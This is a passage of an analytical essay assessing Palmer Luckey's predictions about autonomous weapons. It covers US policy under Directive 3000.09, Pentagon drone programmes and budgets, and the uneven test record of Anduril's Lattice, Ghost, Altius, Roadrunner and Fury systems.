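Soldiers make mistakes too, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than they do, because machines don't panic or take revenge. Whether he is right is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one weapon to the next. But a software fault may recur in every copy of a weapon, while a mistake made by a frightened soldier usually isn't repeated across a whole force.

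Someone must also be held responsible for the mistake. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if a machine truly chooses its targets, we can't fairly blame its programmer or its commander, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch made the legal version of the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). Commanders are generally liable only for crimes they knew of or should have known of, programmers rarely intend any crime, and American law protects arms makers from many civil suits.

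Luckey replies that a person remains responsible for each use of force. An officer who sends an autonomous drone over a crowded town can be held responsible, just as one who shelled the town could be. It is much harder to hold someone responsible when the weapon does something that neither the officer nor the manufacturer could have predicted, and harder still if the drone leaves no record of its attack.

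### What American policy allows

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Its main policy on them is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

A military service must normally get approval from senior officials before it develops a new autonomous weapon and again before it fields one. The officials examine, among other things, whether the weapon is lawful, whether its tests were realistic and whether it will stop when it should. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

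The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the 2023 directive was still in place in mid-2026 and that "appropriate levels" has never been clearly defined. That June, a Senate committee finished a draft law that would make the review a legal requirement. It would also require every autonomous weapon to have a way for a person to intervene and to record the data and logic behind its choice of target. Those records would partly close the gap in accountability.

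The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is hardly hostile to such weapons. It would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts, just as the Pentagon was proposing to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The same month, President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). American policy therefore already permits most of what Luckey wants, and money and production have held him back more than law.

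### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised that a programme called Replicator would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest, to offset China's advantage in numbers. Bajak (2023) warned of immense technological and personnel challenges in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*.

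Replicator missed its target, and press reports in 2025 put deliveries in the hundreds. According to DroneXL (2026), the Pentagon later moved the effort to Special Operations Command and renamed it the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

Not everything Replicator delivered was an autonomous weapon, because the programme's definition of "autonomous" included drones that only fly themselves. Its best-known purchase, the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, is semi-autonomous because an operator picks the target.

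Under a newer programme, Drone Dominance, the Pentagon aims to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones, and it had begun receiving some by June 2026. The drones largely resemble Ukraine's piloted first-person-view drones. The programme follows Luckey's advice about buying cheap weapons in large numbers more closely than his advice about autonomy.

The Pentagon has created offices faster than it has fielded weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that a single manager oversee all uncrewed systems. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to have it operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo,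 Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

Hegseth named the project to build it after Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in 1415. Each longbow needed one trained person to aim it, as most of today's attack drones do.

### The $54.6 billion request

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October, the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The $75 billion figure in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) also includes other drone spending and technology for shooting drones down.

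Neither figure is a budget for autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion would cover "all unmanned efforts", including training and upkeep, so the total includes remotely piloted drones. The published totals don't separate these from autonomous ones. Part of the difficulty is that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

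The request was also risky because, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported, most of DAWG's money was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Puresource News, an anonymous site, says only $1 billion was in the ordinary budget, which is consistent with the gap between the two official figures.

By June, two senior Republican senators doubted that the package could pass. If it failed, the Pentagon might sacrifice some expensive traditional weapons to protect cheap autonomous ones, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in Freedberg's *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026). In October, Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). The Republican chairman of the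 House Armed Services Committee said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

According to Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, Congress had not settled the 2027 defence budget as of 23 November, and the Senate's top Democrat on defence spending thought there was no time left for reconciliation. Congress had therefore approved none of the $54.6 billion.

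The best guide to what Congress might approve is the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill. The bill's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, again without separating autonomous systems from piloted ones. That includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If this comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, DAWG would get around 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted. That would still be nearly 18 times what it had in 2026, so it would not amount to a rejection.

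The committee's other choices are less encouraging for Luckey. It added about $4.1 billion for 25 more F-35 fighters, more than it added for DAWG. It also added $360 million for Chinook helicopters, on which the Pentagon had proposed to spend less or nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). New multiyear contracts for nine established munitions, including the Tomahawk, would get $40.6 billion, compared with $1.9 billion for newer weapons such as low-cost cruise missiles.

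The committee objects mainly to one-off funding. It noted in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that almost a year after Congress approved the previous reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. Manufacturers need steady orders before they will invest in production. Anduril especially needs them because it builds factories with its own money and hopes the government will buy what they make.

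### A $20 billion ceiling and an $87 million order

In March 2026 the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $20 billion (Bloomberg Government, *US Army Awards Anduril Contract Worth as Much as $20 billion*, 2026). The first reported order under it was for $87 million, about 0.4 percent of that maximum.

The gap is not improper. Such an agreement saves the Army from negotiating every purchase separately, and orders may grow. But if the Army spent the full amount evenly over the five-year base period, it would pay Anduril $4 billion a year, nearly as much as the company expected to earn from all its customers in 2026. One small order is very weak evidence that the Army will spend that much.

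The agreement also covers software, hardware and services in general, so even the full $20 billion would not represent spending on autonomous weapons alone. The Air Force's production award for Anduril's uncrewed fighter and orders for its Roadrunner interceptor are better evidence of demand for particular machines.

### Did the forecast help to bring itself about?

Luckey is well placed to influence what the government buys. He hosted fundraisers for Donald Trump in 2020 and 2024. Michael Obadal, then a senior director at Anduril, became the Army's second-ranking civilian in 2025, the year before the Army signed its agreement with the company. These ties gave Anduril access, but they don't show that it won the agreement through favouritism.

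The Pentagon's change of direction can also be explained without Luckey. The Biden administration launched Replicator, and Luckey had raised money for Biden's opponent. A Pentagon official defending the 2027 request to DefenseScoop cited drone-on-drone fighting in Ukraine. The war would probably have pushed Washington towards cheap drones even if Anduril had never existed. Luckey more likely influences how much autonomy the Pentagon asks for and which companies it asks.

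Project Meridian gives Luckey a more direct role. Hegseth announced the 120-day study on 30 September 2026 and chose Luckey to lead it with Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. It is due in late January 2027. In remarks that Terrill quoted, Hegseth said the study will identify "the domains that we must conquer, and capabilities we must master", but will not set out strategy.

In *Project Meridian*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that those domains run "from subterranean depths to the cislunar frontier", the space between the Earth and the Moon. Luckey has predicted that underground vehicles will define war later this century, and he lists subterranean warfare among Anduril's product areas. Musk's SpaceX launches rockets. Begeek's *Elon Musk et Palmer Luckey au cœur du futur militaire américain* (2026) raised the question of a conflict of interest.

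If Meridian recommends underground vehicles and the Pentagon orders some from Anduril, the orders will be poor evidence that Luckey foresaw the future of war. His prediction will be confirmed only if an army comes to rely on the vehicles in the field. Luckey has warned about a similar incentive in another industry, telling the Hoover Institution that nobody should let a private company develop both biological weapons and the defences against them unsupervised, because sooner or later "someone is gonna follow the incentive".

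## What Anduril has delivered: Lattice, Ghost, Roadrunner and Fury

Anduril has delivered a lot of equipment, but its best-established products are surveillance towers and Lattice, the software that runs them, neither of which is a weapon. Its small drones performed badly in Ukraine at first, and their record since then is disputed. Fury, its uncrewed fighter, has gone into production but is still being tested.

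### Lattice on the border

Lattice merges data from cameras, radars and other sensors, identifies objects and can direct drones and weapons. One of its earliest uses was in towers that monitor the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The towers are autonomous only in that nobody has to watch their camera feeds. Their software classifies moving shapes as people, vehicles or animals and alerts Border Patrol agents, who decide whether to respond.

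CBP has deployed more than 350 standard towers, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*. In December 2025, CBP ordered more than 200 long-range towers for $363 million, or up to $1.8 million each. Anduril had delivered more than 40 of these when Defense Daily reported the order, and was building more than 15 a month. At exactly 15 a month, 200 towers would take just over 13 months, so the one-year contract looks tight but achievable.

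A 2025 law restricted funding for new border towers to autonomous models, and CBP confirmed to The Intercept (2025) that this left Anduril as the only approved vendor. The government plans to go from 830 border towers of all makes to 2,300 by 2034, according to *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders* (Gullo, 2026).

It is harder to say how well the towers work. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), an MIT Technology Review investigation, describes the death of José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico in April 2024 within range of three new Anduril towers. Workers at a landfill noticed him before the Border Patrol did, and he died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower. The reporters compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the positions of nearly 600 towers. More than 1,050 people had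 died within a tower's advertised range since 2015, including more than 110 near towers that Anduril had built since 2021, according to the summary in *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026).

Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers once it has them, and that a death nearby does not mean a tower missed anyone. That is a reasonable point, and "within range" can also mean behind a hill, as it did for one of the Anduril towers in *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026), which describes reporters' work near San Diego. But the reporters estimated that more than half of the remains there lay where a camera had a clear view. Agents told them that the software sometimes mistook groups of people for cattle, and that there were too few agents to answer the alerts.

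The deaths can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people the towers should have detected, and CBP doesn't formally investigate the deaths. The cattle example is still a reason to be less confident than Luckey that software could never mistake a destroyer for a fishing boat. People walking through scrub are much closer than ships to what an autonomous weapon would have to identify on land.

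### The boats that stopped

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, but more than a dozen stopped, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* excerpts the original Wall Street Journal article by Shelby Holliday and colleagues. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software was corrected and checked immediately. They also accused Anduril of misguiding the military.

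The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril blamed the episode on a software fault that it later fixed, and argued that large exercises are the right place to find such faults.

A dozen idle boats are a hazard to everything around them, even if idling is a sensible response when one boat has a fault. The boats almost certainly didn't fail independently. If each of the 30 had an independent 10 percent chance of stopping, the odds of 13 or more stopping would be less than one in 400,000. A shared fault is a particular problem for Luckey's vision of one person commanding a hundred machines, because it can disable most of them at once and leave that person with far more work than they can handle.

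### The Army's command network

The Army is using Lattice as the basis of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network meant to let commanders see data from many sensors and programs in one place. On 5 September 2025 an Army technology official, Gabriele Chiulli, signed a memo finding "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" in the prototype. Chiulli thought an intruder could gain lasting access without anyone noticing, and wanted the system treated as "very high risk", according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025). Breaking Defense obtained the memo first, and Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army had already dealt with several of the risks.

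Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot". According to The Sunday Guardian, the Army said it had fixed many of the flaws within days or weeks, though one application remained vulnerable.

The Army's next decisions support Anduril. In June 2026 it chose the company over Lockheed Martin to lead work on the network's shared data layer, after the two had developed rival systems for almost a year. Lockheed kept a leading role with one division, the 25th Infantry, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In October Anduril won a five-year Army contract with a ceiling of $1.8 billion, of which $162.8 million, or 9 percent, was for the base period (DefenseScoop, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026).

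Between those two decisions, the Army tested NGC2 in the Mojave Desert and declared it "ready to scale" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*). The hardware worked poorly in the heat, and soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Soldiers also struggled with new drones that weren't yet connected to the network. Even so, NGC2 has moved beyond trials. By September, an armored corps in Texas had begun replacing its old network with it.

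NGC2 is not an autonomous weapon. In a 2025 live-fire exercise, soldiers used the prototype while firing 26 missions with ordinary howitzers. Anduril describes a similar division of labour at sea in Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026): a seabed sensor detects an underwater drone, Lattice passes the track to a Navy operator within seconds, and the operator decides what to do. US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, also used an Anduril counter-drone kit in 2026.

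### Ghost: a drone that lost its way

Luckey told NPR that Anduril had equipment in Ukraine from the second week of the war (Michigan Public, 2024). Early deliveries included about 40 Ghosts, small helicopter drones used for reconnaissance. *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* (Reuters) cites four people who said the drones struggled against Russian jamming and frustrated the soldiers who flew them. Someone with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could throw a drone off its planned route.

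This is awkward for Luckey because he illustrated his 2018 forecast about jamming with one of Anduril's helicopter drones. Software that can find white cars isn't much help to a drone that can't determine its location. His forecast held up in Ukraine mainly because of other companies' drones.

Anduril correctly said that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. It redesigned the aircraft and sent the new version, Ghost X, to the front in December 2023. The company says Ghost X met new performance standards there and in US government jamming tests. The US Army selected it in September 2024.

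In January 2025 a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an American exercise in Hohenfels, Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. A spokesman for the 10th Mountain Division, which took part, said Ghost X had performed strongly in cold, in heat and at altitude but needed better power management in extreme cold.

Anduril says one of the division's brigades flew Ghost X for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties and "performed 300 percent more effectively" than units without the drone. The 300 percent figure means little without a definition of effectiveness. The Army's decision to buy Ghost X and the spokesman's mixed but favourable comments are better evidence that the redesign worked.

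### Altius: the claim of "hundreds of millions"

Altius is a small winged drone that can watch an area or carry a warhead, depending on the model. In March 2025 Luckey said Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". According to Reuters, Anduril sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023. The company says it has sent hundreds since the invasion.

If Anduril had sent 300 Altius drones by the time Luckey spoke, each would have had to destroy about $670,000 worth of equipment on average, counting the misses. Anduril has said that heavy jamming early in the war limited many drones to hit rates of 10 to 15 percent. If Altius had the same hit rate, each hit would have had to destroy between $4.4 million and $6.7 million of equipment. With only 100 drones, the range would be $13 million to $20 million. Air-defence radars can cost that much, but trucks and most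 tanks don't.

The claim is therefore possible, but it needs evidence, such as a list of targets or video like that which Ukrainian units file for their own strikes. Ukraine's armed forces declined to tell Reuters how Anduril's equipment had performed. The Wall Street Journal reported that soldiers in the SBU, Ukraine's security service, stopped using their Altius drones in 2024 after finding that the drones crashed and missed their targets.

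Anduril, however, says its systems have "proven effective against a large number of high-value enemy assets". Britain announced a £30 million contract in March 2025 to send more Altius drones for use in the Black Sea, and its defence ministry said the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them. Both reports could be true, since the navy got later models and used them over water, where fewer hills block the signal. But the navy's view was relayed by the British government, which arranged the deal.

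Two more Altius drones crashed in November 2025 during US Air Force tests at Eglin, in Florida. One nosedived 8,000 feet and the other spiralled to the ground. On the same day, the Pentagon announced a further purchase worth up to $50 million (DroneXL, 2025). Anduril called the crashes isolated and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. It also said it had paused a demonstration because of a recoiling launch tube, and that Altius "flew successfully" two days later. Anduril's response doesn't explain why the two drones crashed at Eglin. The flight hours don't show how many flights ended badly, and Reuters could not find out.

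Taiwan has received 131 Anduril drones and wouldn't comment on how they perform. Nothing Reuters reported for or against Altius describes the drone finding and choosing its own target in combat. Luckey told NPR that Anduril's drones for Ukraine could do this.

### Is failing a lot a good sign?

Anduril's general defence is that it fails often on purpose. Its engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and the company compares its setbacks to a SpaceX Starship blowing up on launch. Chief executive Brian Schimpf blamed established contractors for some of the criticism, telling Semafor that "they're gonna fight dirty".

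Luckey was more combative. After the Journal reported that a test of Anduril's Anvil counter-drone system had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, he replied that the fire covered 0.0002 percent of the test site and that Camp Pendleton, a Marine base, has more than 200 fires a year, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). The comparison with Camp Pendleton is fairer than the percentage, which can't be right because it implies a test site of 11 million acres, larger than Maryland.

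Frequent failures are defensible in a prototype, because a company that crashes cheap aircraft early may well learn faster than one that spends years avoiding a crash. Anduril's rival General Atomics, for example, lost one of its uncrewed jets in April 2026, fixed the software and was flying again about six weeks later. This defence is weak for Altius, which Anduril had described as battle-ready, because Ukrainians had already taken it to war and needed it to work when they launched it.

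### Roadrunner

Roadrunner is a jet-powered interceptor that takes off vertically and is designed to destroy incoming drones. If it doesn't attack anything, it can return and land. An operator can therefore launch one at an unidentified radar track and recall it if the track turns out to be harmless, which isn't possible with an ordinary missile.

The Pentagon ordered more than 500 Roadrunners in 2024, along with jamming equipment, for $249,978,466. That is at most just under $500,000 per interceptor, even with the jamming equipment included. Many naval missiles cost more, but a Shahed drone is usually thought to cost only tens of thousands of dollars. Reusing Roadrunners saves money only after false alarms, because one that hits its target is destroyed too.

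Anduril planned to deliver all 500 Roadrunners by the end of 2025, and the Navy has put some on destroyers. The order and the deployment don't establish whether all 500 arrived on time or whether one has shot down an enemy drone, which are harder tests. A proposed sale to Kuwait is worth $1.98 billion, about eight times the Pentagon's order, but it too is evidence of demand.

Even if Roadrunner chose its targets unaided, it would do little for Luckey's broader forecast, since Aegis can already defend ships that way.

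### Fury and the factory in Ohio

Fury is Anduril's entry in the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. Anduril acquired the design in 2023. Cushman reports in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight* that the aircraft was due to fly in the summer of 2025 but first flew on 31 October, which Anduril said was 556 days after development began. That count starts in April 2024, when the Air Force awarded the development contract, so it leaves out work done on the design before Anduril acquired it, though development was still quick for a jet.

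A nail damaged an engine during a ground test run, which The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* treats as an ordinary part of development. After the first flight, Anduril said it still had to prove the aircraft's speed, manoeuvrability, stealth and weapons (Breaking Defense, 2025). In July 2026, Fury carried out a simulated long-range strike with an inert air-to-air missile. Air Force officials insist that a person will still decide when to fire (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*), which would make Fury semi-autonomous regardless of how much of the flying it does by itself.

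On 17 June 2026 the Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics production contracts, four months ahead of schedule. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the exact price is classified but is less than about $30 million per aircraft. The Air Force hasn't disclosed how it will divide the order, but says the split will depend partly on how fast each company delivers.

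Anduril builds Fury at Arsenal-1, a $1 billion factory near Columbus, Ohio. It began manufacturing there in March 2026, four months earlier than planned, and rolled out the first aircraft on 27 July. The company says the line can already deliver up to 150 a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*.

| Measure | Number of aircraft |
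|---|---|
| Capacity that Anduril claims | Up to 150 a year |
| Built in Ohio by 27 July 2026 | 1 |
| Air Force purchases by 2030, both companies | At least 150 |
| Air Force goal for 2032, both companies | At least 500 |

*Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (DefenseScoop, 2026) gives the goal of 500, and also reported in September that aircraft were coming off both companies' lines. One aircraft isn't enough to confirm a production rate of almost three a week, and the Air Force may not test the claim for years. At that rate, Anduril could build its share of the first 150 in six months if the companies split them evenly. For now it has much more capacity than orders. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to start buying in 2027, enough for about 33 aircraft at $30 million each, or somewhat more if the price is lower.

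WIRED interviewed 37 current and former employees and contractors about safety and production problems across Anduril's manufacturing. One worker burned his hand when an igniter misfired. His gloves were not rated for fire. The interviewees were anonymous, and their accounts don't show that the Ohio line has the same problems.

Even if the Air Force buys a full fleet of Furies, they might run on a rival's software. The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from the software that decides how to carry out an order such as searching an area, which it calls mission autonomy. Common technical standards let the Air Force move this software from one company's jet to another's. Six companies may compete for the work, and three of them, Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, have won funding for the first of two six-month rounds, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of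 air superiority with CCA contracts*. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives its crews what they need, and it plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027.
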